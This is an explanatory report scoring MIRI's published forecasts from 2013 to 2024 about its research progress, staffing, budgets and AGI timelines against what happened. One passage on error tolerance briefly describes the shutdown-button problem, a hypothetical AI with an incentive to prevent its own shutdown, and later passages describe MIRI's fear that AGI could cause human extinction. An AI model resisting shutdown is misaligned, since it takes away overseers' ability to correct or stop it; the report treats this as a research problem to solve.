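# MIRI's expectations about AI timelines and research progress, 2013–2024, compared with what happened

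## MIRI's public statements and how they can be scored

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI systems smarter than people. It studies alignment, or how to build AI that reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. In most years between 2013 and 2024, it told donors and readers what it expected. Some of these statements concerned its own research, staff and budget, while others concerned the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, and how governments and the public would respond. Many of the dates in them have passed, so anyone can compare them with what happened. The comparison requires care because MIRI changed course more than once, and much of what it published consisted of hopes or appeals for money rather than forecasts.

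### What MIRI has worked on

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI (2024), a strategy update by its chief executive Malo Bourgon, the founders wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, which is close to the opposite of MIRI's present aim. They assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to reject that assumption, and around 2003 the group turned to alignment. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in better reasoning and in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future).

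MIRI (2013) explained that it would spend less on public outreach and more on mathematical research. It had dropped its old name, the Singularity Institute, spun off its rationality training and let Singularity University acquire its annual conference. MIRI chose mathematics partly because a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. This work grew into agent foundations, the study of how an ideal reasoning system should reason, make decisions and trust its successors. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) presented the agenda that December, with six supporting papers.

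In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort to an engineering-heavy programme. Soares (2018) described staff writing software to test their intuitions and looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand and align more easily than today's machine learning. He also announced that MIRI would keep most results private by default. By the end of 2020 the leadership had lost hope in the programme. MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 searching for better plans, supporting smaller research efforts and writing up its background views. From 2023 it put policy and communications first, although it had cut its outreach in 2013 and its director had still insisted in 2018 that its job was research, not outreach. That priority has not changed since. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025) describes a communications team and a governance team, and gives yearly spending of $5.4 million to $7.7 million for 2019–2024.

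MIRI regards its readiness to drop a failed belief or strategy as part of its character, and that may well be a virtue. But a forecast that MIRI would do something by a certain date is still scored as wrong if MIRI decided not to do it, even if the decision was wise.

### Who speaks for MIRI

Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in 2011 and left in 2015 for GiveWell, a charity evaluator, as he announced in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (2015). Nate Soares, a MIRI research fellow, succeeded him on 1 June, according to Muehlhauser's *June 2015 Newsletter* (2015), and led MIRI until 2023. By then Bourgon had written the annual reviews for 2015 and 2016 and the 2020 strategy update, which MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) credits to him as chief operating officer. In October 2023 MIRI announced that Bourgon had become chief executive, on a trial basis from February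 and formally in June. Soares became president, and Yudkowsky became chair of the board, a title MIRI chose to reflect how much weight his views already carried.

Signed posts on the MIRI blog count as institutional statements, not just personal opinions. In the first footnote to his 2018 update, Soares explained that various staff had put the text together, that he had not written all of it, and that the byline "Nate" meant he endorsed it. He added that bylines had roughly meant this on the blog "for a while now". For example, a colleague wrote MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), but Soares was responsible for the ideas, according to a footnote. "A while" is vague, and applying this rule to posts from Muehlhauser's time is an inference, though the 2013 strategy post does set out plans for the whole organisation and uses "we" throughout.

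Soares's yearly forecasts of research progress are a borderline case. In MIRI (2016) he called that year's set "personal predictions". But he made them as director, in a MIRI strategy update, and Bourgon (2016) described the previous year's set as what "we" had expected, so they count as MIRI's. The capacity in which someone speaks matters much more than the place of publication. Bourgon (2023) wrote *Written statement* to share MIRI's perspective with a US Senate forum, so it counts as institutional although the Senate published it. An institutional post can also contain a personal view. In a footnote to the 2024 update, MIRI's research manager, Lisa Thiergart, dissented from putting policy and communications ahead of research, and the footnote counts only as her view.

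Staff comments on internet forums do not count as statements by MIRI. In late 2025 Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered a sceptical reader on the Effective Altruism Forum. He marked his answer as "opinion of an employee" and said he could not speak for Yudkowsky, Soares or Bourgon. He also wrote that when people at MIRI give a project some percentage chance of working out, they seem to be "actually pretty calibrated". This may be true, but he gave no list of forecasts and outcomes, so outsiders cannot check it, and MIRI did not publish it as its own view.

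### The five research areas

MIRI graded its research in five areas on a scale from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). The grade depended on the largest single result of the year, so even ten modest results would earn only a modest grade. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) had described the problems, often through small puzzles.

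Logical uncertainty is doubt about things that already follow from what one knows. Picture a box with a Rube Goldberg machine inside, which takes a ball and drops it out of one of two chutes. A reasoner might know every part of the machine and still be unable to work out which chute, and standard probability theory has no room for that kind of doubt. MIRI graded this topic together with naturalized induction, the question of how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself. (In the classical theory the learner sits outside the world and watches it through a single channel.)

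Decision theory is the study of how to choose the best available action. The difficulty is working out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. For example, a program might play the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A program that treats its copy's move as fixed will betray, even though the two will make the same move and would both gain by cooperating. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that two standard formulations of decision theory cannot describe an ideal procedure for choosing.

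Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, concerns how an AI can trust a smarter successor. An AI that designs a better version of itself cannot check in advance everything the new version will do, because if it could, the new version would not be smarter. It also cannot conclude that the successor is sound just because it reasons the same way, since that argument leads to inconsistency in formal logic.

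Error tolerance means building systems that their makers can still correct after making a mistake. The usual toy example is a shutdown button. The system should switch off when someone presses it, and should have no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

Value specification is the problem of giving a system the right goals. Suppose a system learns from many scenes of happy people marked "good". The simplest lesson it could draw is that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and it might then build large numbers of crude animatronic figures.

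MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) merged most of the last three areas into a single category, "robust delegation". MIRI warned that this made its predictions look more accurate than they were. In 2016 it had expected too much progress in some areas and too little in another, and those errors cancel out when the areas are combined. It is therefore fairer to score the original five areas separately.

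### What counts as a forecast

A statement can be scored only if it has a date, an outcome that somebody could check, and a deadline. A forecast published after the event proves little. Soares's expectations for 2015 appeared in 2016, next to the results, and although they may be honest, nobody outside MIRI can rule out that hindsight shaped them. He made his forecasts for 2016 early that year, but MIRI didn't publish them until August. Starting in 2017, he published his forecasts in the spring.

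In 2013, MIRI wrote that its workshops would "probably produce" further mathematical progress. Almost any theorem would count as progress, so the statement was very unlikely to prove false. By contrast, anyone with MIRI's accounts can check its 2017 budget, which gave a range of $2.1 million to $2.5 million and a point estimate of $2.25 million.

Five verdicts cover the cases:

- *Met*: the outcome happened by the deadline, or the number fell within the stated range.
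- *Missed*: it did not.
- *Partly met*: the statement had several parts and only some came true.
- *Still open*: the deadline had not arrived by the end of 2024.
- *Too vague to score*: reasonable people could look at the same events and disagree about whether the statement came true.

Goals need to be treated separately from forecasts, because people often set goals they expect to miss. In 2015, according to Bourgon, MIRI's goal was significant progress in five of six focus areas (here he counted logical uncertainty and naturalized induction separately), but it expected only modest progress in most of them. A goal can also turn into a forecast. In mid-2015 MIRI wanted a core research team of about ten. In March 2017, Bourgon wrote in MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) that he expected to have ten research fellows within three to four months, which set a deadline that can be checked.

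Fundraising targets are not forecasts. They state how much money MIRI could use, and a shortfall mostly reflects what donors decided. In autumn 2016 MIRI asked for $750,000 and raised $595,947. That shortfall would be a forecasting error only if MIRI had said it expected to raise the full amount. In 2015 MIRI described what it would do at various funding levels instead of publishing a mid-year strategic plan. Plans for funding levels it did not reach cannot be scored.

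### Reasons for doubt and for trust

MIRI relied on donations and needed recruits, so it had a motive to sound hopeful, and many of these posts included requests to readers. In the 2018 update, Soares invited engineers to apply for work that he and several colleagues saw as having a significant chance of improving humanity's odds of survival. Secrecy made this hope harder to test, and Soares acknowledged that it would make it difficult for donors to know whether the work deserved support. MIRI also assigned the grades itself. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had its advisers and eight academics review five of MIRI's best results from 2015–2016, and judged progress on agent foundations relatively limited.

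MIRI also published its failures where donors would see them. In its review of 2016, MIRI reported a missed fundraising target, slower hiring than planned, disappointing progress in two research areas and Open Philanthropy's critical reviews. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) included Soares's judgement that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", and MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans before making its case. MIRI was not obliged to use the word "failed", though admitting failure was perhaps less risky than usual that year because it already had about $6.4 million from donors.

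### Average error, baselines and calibration

Scoring a numerical forecast only as met or missed discards how far off it was. Average error, the average distance between forecasts and outcomes regardless of direction, keeps that information. It means little without a comparison to the error of a baseline, a simple rule that anyone could have followed without special knowledge.

Suppose an orchard owner forecasts each harvest on a scale of 1 to 5 and grades it afterwards. The harvest before the first forecast was a 3.

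| Year | Outcome | Owner's forecast | Baseline: same as last year | Baseline: always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Average error | | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

The owner does better than the first rule but only as well as the second, so it is too early to say she has any insight into apples.

A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often her forecasts come true. If a farmer often says she is 80% sure of a good harvest, for example, about 80% of those harvests should turn out good. It takes many forecasts to show this. Over twelve forecasts made at 80% confidence, a perfectly calibrated person will get eight or fewer right about one time in five. An overconfident person who is right only 60% of the time will get nine or more right slightly more than one time in five. A score of eight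 or nine out of twelve could therefore easily come from either of them.

MIRI made fifteen graded research forecasts, five a year for 2015 to 2017, none of them expressed as a percentage. MIRI explained that each number combines the chance of an important result with its likely size, so a forecast of 2 might mean a near-certain small advance or a small chance of a large one. The forecasts are also not independent of one another. In 2016 logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, raised the grades in two areas. With so few forecasts, one can test whether Soares did better than a simple rule, but not whether he was well calibrated.

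## Forecasts of research results, 2013–2018

In April 2013, soon after turning to mathematics, MIRI announced a series of small research workshops. Each would bring together four to eight people and cost about $5,000, and MIRI thought each would probably produce further progress. It had some grounds for optimism, because the first workshop, which four people attended in November 2012, had produced a new logic. Alfred Tarski had shown that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The new logic gets around this limit by giving sentences probabilities, which it can describe almost exactly.

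A second workshop, with twelve participants, was under way when MIRI made the forecast. By July, Muehlhauser (2013) had reported a paper from it on the prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. Earlier work had shown how such programs can cooperate, but only with opponents whose code they recognise, so two programs that behave identically might fail to cooperate. In the new approach, a program looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it doesn't matter how the opponent's code is written. In 2015, according to Bourgon, MIRI's Andrew Critch proved that programs with limited computing resources can cooperate in the same way.

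The forecast therefore came true, but it was easy to meet, and its best-documented success came from a workshop that had already begun when the forecast was made. Muehlhauser listed papers but not costs, so the $5,000 figure remains unchecked. MIRI wrote in *2013 in Review* that it also wanted the workshops to help it find people to hire. The workshops and fellowship of summer 2015 led to a job offer for Scott Garrabrant, who joined that December and soon produced what was possibly MIRI's most significant technical result.

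### Five problems in five years

In June 2015, ten days after Soares became director, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what advances MIRI hoped to achieve in the next five years. Soares joked that the answer was friendly AI, since the reader had written "hope" and not "expect". He added that his actual expectations were very volatile.

Soares returned to the subject in October 2016, when MIRI took questions on the same forum (MIRI 2016). He recalled naming five big problems in 2015 and saying he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. The problems were reasoning well under logical uncertainty, finding the best decision given a goal and a model of the world, learning about an environment from inside it, making goals refer to the right things in a realistic model of the world, and reasoning about smarter reasoners. Garrabrant had since developed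 logical induction, which Soares counted as serious progress on two of the five, maybe three.

The probabilities that a reasoner gives to unproved claims should respect logic. If a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, for example, the probabilities of those two outputs should not add up to more than 1. They should also reflect patterns. Someone who has seen many digits of π should think a distant digit equally likely to be a 5 or a 3, even without a proof that the digits are evenly spread. By early 2016, MIRI had one algorithm that respected logic and another that learned patterns, but the two seemed incompatible. Garrabrant then found a single algorithm that does both. (It came to him on his walk to work, according to Bourgon.)

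The method resembles a stock market in which every claim has a share that pays a dollar if the claim is true, and the share's price is the claim's probability. Suppose "the output is 3" and "the output is 7" both trade at 60 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe at most a dollar. Or suppose "this digit is a 5" always trades at 20 cents, but only a tenth of those shares pay out. A trader can make unlimited profits by continuing to sell them. Garrabrant's algorithm sets prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. MIRI told donors that the method "outpaces deduction", meaning it arrives at reasonable probabilities before anyone has a proof. It also gives sensible probabilities to claims about its own probabilities, where self-reference usually leads to paradox.

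All this concerns an ideal reasoner, and nobody at MIRI presented it as software to run. But it was real progress on the first of the five problems, made in the first sixteen months of a five-year period. The grades MIRI gave its 2016 research suggest that reasoning about smarter reasoners was another of the problems Soares had in mind.

His statement is too vague to score as a forecast, so it is hard to give him much credit for it. He gave no probability, and people can be thrilled by an event they thought 10% likely or 60% likely. He also decided for himself what counted as serious progress. The statement is more useful as a standard set in advance, because one strong result on a named problem was enough to meet it, and MIRI had one.

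### The yearly ratings

MIRI's progress ratings are easier to check. Each cell of the table gives MIRI's forecast, followed by the grade it later gave itself. The logical uncertainty category includes naturalized induction.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 (forecast only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 |
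| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 |

MIRI published all of these numbers in March 2018, and they match its other posts with one exception. Its review of 2017, published that November, gave the 2016 forecast for logical uncertainty as 3 (MIRI 2018). This is almost certainly a slip, because Soares had predicted "sizable" progress, a 5, in August 2016. The 2015 figures also agree with Bourgon's review of that year, which reported that progress matched MIRI's expectations except on logical uncertainty, where there was more than expected, and error tolerance, where there was less.

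Eight of the fifteen forecasts for 2015 to 2017 were exactly right, and the average error was 0.93 points. Grades averaged 0.27 points higher than the forecasts, so MIRI slightly underestimated itself. That difference came entirely from 2017, since the overestimates and underestimates in 2015 and 2016 cancelled out.

The two largest errors were both in Vingean reflection, where Soares forecast a 1 for 2016 and again for 2017, and MIRI gave itself a 4 both times. The first error would have been hard to avoid. MIRI had seen no major advance in the area since late 2012 and planned to spend less time on it until better tools came along. Logical induction turned out to be such a tool, and it helped with several problems about how a reasoner can trust its successors. The 2017 error is harder to excuse, because Soares recorded his forecast in March 2017, the same month that MIRI (2017) described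 the 2016 surprise and hoped the new tools would bring more progress. He did have a reason to expect less progress in every area, since MIRI was moving researchers' time to work it did not plan to publish.

Soares forecast a 3 for error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016, but the grade was 1 each time. After the 2015 result, Bourgon suggested that the problem might be less tractable than MIRI had thought. Soares repeated his forecast because a new research agenda on machine learning was about to give the area much more attention. But that work was still at an early stage, and staff also spent much of 2016 writing up results and proposals. Soares later named the time spent on writing as one of MIRI's main mistakes that year.

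In both areas the forecasts followed MIRI's plans for its staff. He lowered his forecast for a topic that MIRI meant to set aside and kept it high for one that MIRI meant to pursue, but the first produced more than he forecast and the second produced less. MIRI likewise described its 2018 numbers as a rough guide to how it would allocate researchers' attention.

His best forecast was on logical uncertainty in 2017. He correctly expected the grade to drop to 2 after two years at 5. His three exactly correct forecasts for decision theory are less impressive, because the grade was 3 every year.

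### Comparison with simple rules

Two baselines help show whether Soares's knowledge of MIRI's plans and people made his forecasts more accurate. One repeats the previous year's grade in each area, and the other always guesses 3. The table gives the average error in points.

| Year | Soares's forecasts | Same as last year | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.8 | no earlier grades | 1.2 |
| 2016 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
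| 2017 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2016–2017 together | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

Over all fifteen forecasts, Soares's average error was slightly lower than the 1.13 he would have got by always guessing 3. Over 2016 and 2017 combined, he did worse than if he had copied the previous year's grades, although he did better in 2017 alone. He did worse overall because of his misses on Vingean reflection. In the other four areas, his average error was 0.5, compared with 0.75 for the copied grades. With so few forecasts, two bad misses in one area are enough to change the ranking.

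The averages also assume that the grades are evenly spaced. Nobody knows whether the step from "limited" to "weak-to-modest" is as large as the step from "modest-to-strong" to "sizable", and MIRI warned that three "limited" results do not add up to one "modest" result. If only exact matches count, Soares's forecasts and the copied grades tie for 2016 and 2017, with five out of ten each.

The labels are also vague. Two mathematicians could disagree about whether a theorem is "modest" or "modest-to-strong", and MIRI never published examples of each grade. Soares used only the labels for 1, 3 and 5 in his forecasts for 2015 and 2016, but MIRI's grades for 2016 included a 2 and a 4, which none of his forecasts could have matched exactly.

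Another problem is that Soares helped grade his own forecasts. He could have made himself look better by giving error tolerance a 2 in 2016, but he did not. Still, a grader might raise scores to give donors good news or lower them to seem honest, and outsiders cannot tell how much either motive affected these grades. MIRI also already had a "sizable" result on logical uncertainty when it published its 2016 forecasts in August 2016, so the 5 → 5 in that row looks less like foresight, even if Soares wrote the number down months earlier.

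### New categories and the end of the forecasts

Garrabrant took over the forecasting for 2018 and changed the categories. Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction became "embedded world-models", and most work on Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification moved to "robust delegation". He also added "subsystem alignment", which covers keeping the parts of an AI system from working against each other, and a category for everything else.

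Merging the categories makes the old forecasts look more accurate than they were, as MIRI warned. Because only the largest result counts, the grade for robust delegation is the highest of the three old grades, and the forecasts are converted the same way. For 2016, forecasts of 1, 3 and 3 become a single 3, and grades of 4, 1 and 2 become a single 4, so three errors totaling six points become one error of one point. In the merged categories, six of the nine forecasts for 2015 to 2017 are exact, and the average error falls from 0.93 to 0.67.

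MIRI did grade 2018, but only in the new categories. In MIRI's *2018 in review* (May 2019), decision theory scored 2 against a forecast of 3, embedded world-models 1 against 3, and robust delegation 1 against 2. Subsystem alignment and the "other" category both scored 2, as Garrabrant had forecast. The average error across the five forecasts was 0.8, and all three misses were overestimates. Across these and the earlier fifteen forecasts, ten of twenty were exact, with an average error of 0.9 and no overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate. These combined figures are only a rough guide because they mix two sets of categories and two forecasters.

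MIRI kept more of its 2018 research private than Garrabrant had expected, which explains part of the shortfall. The ratings covered work that MIRI had not yet written up but left out work it did not expect to publish soon, so a low grade could mean either that MIRI made little progress or that it kept its progress private. One result on reasoning about logical claims, which Garrabrant rated a 2, was written up in 2018, but he credited it to 2017 because MIRI's researchers had found it then. Counting it for 2018 would have reduced the year's largest error from two points to one.

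MIRI then stopped making these forecasts, explaining that it could not easily predict what it would disclose in 2019. It also warned readers not to take the 2018 grades as a measure of its overall progress.

### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI's research provides one outside check on the grades. To help decide how much money to give MIRI, Open Philanthropy asked it for five of its best papers or results from the previous eighteen months, preferably by newer staff. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with reflective reasoning, the subject of MIRI's work on Vingean reflection. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. MIRI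 had not yet written up the remaining result, logical induction, and wanted to keep it confidential. Only Dewey and one adviser, Paul Christiano, reviewed it, after a presentation in person.

Open Philanthropy's reviewers mostly found MIRI's work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for making AI safe. It gave MIRI $500,000 for a year and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

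The reviewers' judgments differed from MIRI's own grades for 2015. MIRI gave itself a 5 for logical uncertainty that year, mainly for splitting the problem into the two halves that Garrabrant later joined. Reviewers read the papers on both halves and did not think the results were important. Their favourite was a paper on reflective reasoning by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, from an area where MIRI had given itself only a 3. Fallenstein and Kumar used a standard computer logic to build a series of proof-checking systems, each able to reason about the one below it. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer called this "an important milestone" and guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project. One of the advisers thought it was the most impressive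 MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited" about it as safety research.

Soares accepted many of the criticisms in his reply, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He agreed that neither of the papers on logical uncertainty was especially compelling alone, but argued that the tension between them mattered because the attempt to resolve it had led to logical induction. He has a point, but it also casts doubt on the grade of 5, which MIRI published in mid-2016, when it knew where the two papers had led. Someone grading the same work in December 2015 might well have chosen a lower number.

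Soares had also forecast the reviews, this time with percentages. For three of the four written papers, he thought "meh" was the most likely verdict from outside reviewers, at 57% to 65%. MIRI (2016) later described the reviews as mostly in line with these forecasts, which he had made with low confidence. That fairly describes their general tone, but he had given the Fallenstein and Kumar paper only a 10% chance of a "good" from outside reviewers, and it got a warm review. He had also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. One reviewer reported several problems in the proofs of another paper and could not confirm its results, but suspected that the proof could be repaired. MIRI posted clarifications.

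MIRI also made a broader defence in advance, saying that reviewers with limited time would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. Yudkowsky argued that the most useful ideas in the field would have simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think them obvious. This is plausible for a young field where much of the work is stating problems clearly. But people doing worthless research could say the same, so the argument weakens the reviews as evidence against MIRI but is not evidence in MIRI's favour.

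Better evidence came from people who read logical induction after its release. In October 2016 MIRI's Rob Bensinger reported that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered it important and theoretically interesting, though Bensinger conceded that no leading decision theorist had publicly endorsed MIRI's work on decision theory in any significant way. The following year Open Philanthropy (2017) received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher regarded in the field as outstanding. Largely because of that review, it renewed its support early and raised it to $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's 5 for 2016 therefore had much firmer support from outsiders than its 5 for 2015. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical that the research was valuable, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it now thought the work had a nontrivial chance of being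 extremely valuable.

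## The 2017 research programme and the plans for staff and money

MIRI's ratings left out the research its leaders cared about most after 2017. That research grew out of ideas from Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, and Fallenstein had begun its predecessor around 2015. Outsiders never saw most of it, but they can compare what MIRI said about the research's prospects with MIRI's later account of the outcome, and check the related hiring plans and budgets.

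### What the programme sought

Most modern AI systems are trained by gradient descent. Engineers start with a large network of adjustable numbers, measure its errors on some examples, and change every number slightly to reduce those errors. They repeat this many times. The finished network may work very well, but nobody chose the individual numbers, so it is hard to tell how it reaches its answers. MIRI thought that an AGI built this way would be too opaque to align.

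Soares described three lines of work in November 2018. The first was to find entirely new foundations for optimization, the search for good solutions, that would be transparent from the start. They would need to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, but would not have to match its speed or computational efficiency. The second was to find parts of cognition that people could understand as cognition, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. The third was to run software experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer.

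Soares measured success by "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. In his example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about subtracting infinity from both sides of an equation, while a student today can learn the clearer concepts developed since. Deconfusion is a sensible aim for a young science, but it is hard to test. Soares acknowledged that people would have to judge the results mostly from abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations.

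### From "very possible" to "largely failed"

MIRI (2017) told donors about the new work and warned that most things tried in an experiment don't work. A year later, Soares was more hopeful. He thought it "very possible" that, with the right recruits, MIRI could resolve enough confusion in time to help whoever built AGI. Nobody involved expected the research to end soon, and some hoped it would eventually lead to ways of tackling every basic alignment problem.

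In December 2019, MIRI (2019) published a more mixed report from Soares. He said progress had been slower than expected, but he felt a little less confused every week. For example, the researchers might notice that three seemingly unrelated problems all called for the same branch of mathematics. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results already but expected some "reasonably soon".

A year later the leadership gave up on the programme as its main effort. MIRI told newsletter readers that it had made less concrete progress than it expected. Soares said the programme had largely failed, by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. If the theory was flawed, the programme never had much chance, but if MIRI carried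 it out badly, his "very possible" may have been fair in 2018. According to MIRI (2020), many staff members, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory, and a few people stayed on to try to rescue the work. MIRI supported it on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

None of these hopes came with a probability or a date, so it was unclear in advance what would count as a miss. The outcome described as "very possible" had no deadline except the arrival of AGI. The expectation that the research would not die soon is a little easier to test. MIRI's leaders gave up 25 months later, which seems soon for a field where, as Soares said in 2019, years can pass between sizeable results. But some of the work continued, so this expectation is also too vague to score.

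The 2019 statement was just as loosely worded, but I count it as missed, because the leaders abandoned the work within a year without the results Soares had expected. It is also the most telling of the three errors, because by then Soares had seen more than two years of the work and had just admitted to being too optimistic about its pace.

### Secrecy

One of Soares's reasons for keeping results private by default was that ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound on every number in a calculation, so engineers know how large the rounding error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy, but no faster. Probability theory cannot classify a picture by itself, but it helped researchers discover modern machine learning. Soares thought it was very hard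 to know in advance which kind of idea MIRI would find.

He also reported that researchers thought more freely in closed rooms and retreats, where they could have an idea first and worry about its dangers later. Explaining early ideas to outsiders took time, and he doubted that outsiders would gain much. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell put it into equations, and he suggested that most scientists could safely wait for the equations.

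Soares admitted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit researchers, help people elsewhere, get scientific feedback and raise money, and that keeping secrets had drawbacks of its own. He expected the combined drawbacks to be substantial, but he still expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall. That forecast cannot be tested, because there was no public version of the programme to compare with the private one.

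Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations for the failure is right, or whether "steady progress" was a fair description in 2019. When MIRI posted *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader was still asking for a list of past outputs and budgets. The reader suggested that MIRI could report the hours spent on each project and whether it was still going on, even if the project was too dangerous to describe.

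This request seems reasonable. In 2016 MIRI had gone further by letting two Open Philanthropy reviewers see logical induction before publication. A similar confidential review of the 2017 programme, with a short public verdict, would have given donors an independent opinion to compare with Soares's. But the secrecy makes MIRI's admission of failure more credible, because few outsiders could have disputed a claim that the programme was slow but promising.

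### Whether anyone would succeed in time

In December 2017, MIRI still thought that a good future would most likely depend on alignment research. It imagined a careful, well-guarded AGI project with a lead over its rivals and a good understanding of its own system. The project would use that system for a few limited tasks, just enough to end the period of greatest danger. MIRI believed that no existing project met its standards, but it saw ways that one could.

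By January 2024, MIRI thought it very unlikely that the alignment field would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares went further and argued that people should not attempt the problem until humanity had found ways to make people smarter. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) told donors that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI now hoped mostly for an international halt to frontier AI development, which had come to seem less far-fetched as the public and policymakers took more interest in the risk.

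One reader disputed the January forecast, arguing that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment and that many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure would be weak evidence of how hard the problem is. The reader added that conceptual breakthroughs often look sudden from outside, as Einstein's did in 1905.

This is a good objection to drawing conclusions from the 2017 programme, especially since Soares did not know why it had failed. But MIRI also based its forecast on its beliefs that most alignment researchers were avoiding the central difficulties and that AGI might be only a few years away. The forecast was unresolved at the end of 2024 and still is in December 2026. Events could prove it wrong, but nobody could confirm that it was right, because nobody would be left alive.

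### Hiring

The 2017 programme needed programmers more than it needed unusual mathematicians, and MIRI expected programmers to be much easier to find, so it planned to grow quickly.

| Statement | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Ten research fellows within three to four months | Probably missed |
| December 2017 | About ten new research staff in two years | Eight by December 2019, with a ninth due in February 2020 |
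| December 2019 | About ten more research staff by the end of 2021 | Missed |

In December 2017 MIRI reported that staff turnover had left it with fewer additional researchers than it had budgeted for that year. This suggests the March forecast was wrong, although the report doesn't give a headcount for the summer.

MIRI came close to its goal of hiring ten people in two years. In November 2018, when it had hired two, MIRI (2018) called the goal "doable (though ambitious)". It had added only three people by May 2019 but reached eight by December, so that assessment was about right. A ninth hire would bring the research team to 20. Before 2017, MIRI had planned to grow slowly and level off at 13 to 17 researchers. It later expected to pass that size much sooner, and it did.

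The next forecast assumed that growth would continue at a similar rate, to about 30 researchers by the end of 2021. Instead, some staff left when MIRI changed course in 2020. MIRI did not say how many, but tax data make it fairly clear that the forecast was wrong. According to Intellispect, a website that compiles data on nonprofits, MIRI employed 31 people in 2021. That figure includes managers and administrators, as well as anyone who worked there for only part of the year. To meet the forecast, almost all of the 31 would have had to be researchers who were still there at the end of the year. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* also gives 2020 as the year when the team was largest.

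The total barely changed in 2022, for which Intellispect lists 32 employees. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) lists 28 for 2024, and by then MIRI was hiring for communications and governance.

### Budgets

MIRI's spending forecasts are the easiest of its statements to check, because it must report its expenses to the US tax authorities. The spending figures below come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, which collects these filings. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

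| Year | Forecast made | Range | Point estimate | Spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | April 2017 | 2.1–2.5 | 2.25 | 2.12 | Met |
| 2018 | December 2017 | none | 2.8 | 3.66 | Too low |
| 2019 | November 2018 | 4.4–5.5 | 4.8 | 6.05 | Missed, too low |
| 2020 | December 2019 | 6.4–7.4 | 6.8 | 7.72 | Missed, too low |
| 2021 | December 2020 | 6.0–7.5 | none | 6.81 | Met |
| 2024 | December 2024 | none | 5.6 | 6.51 | Too low |

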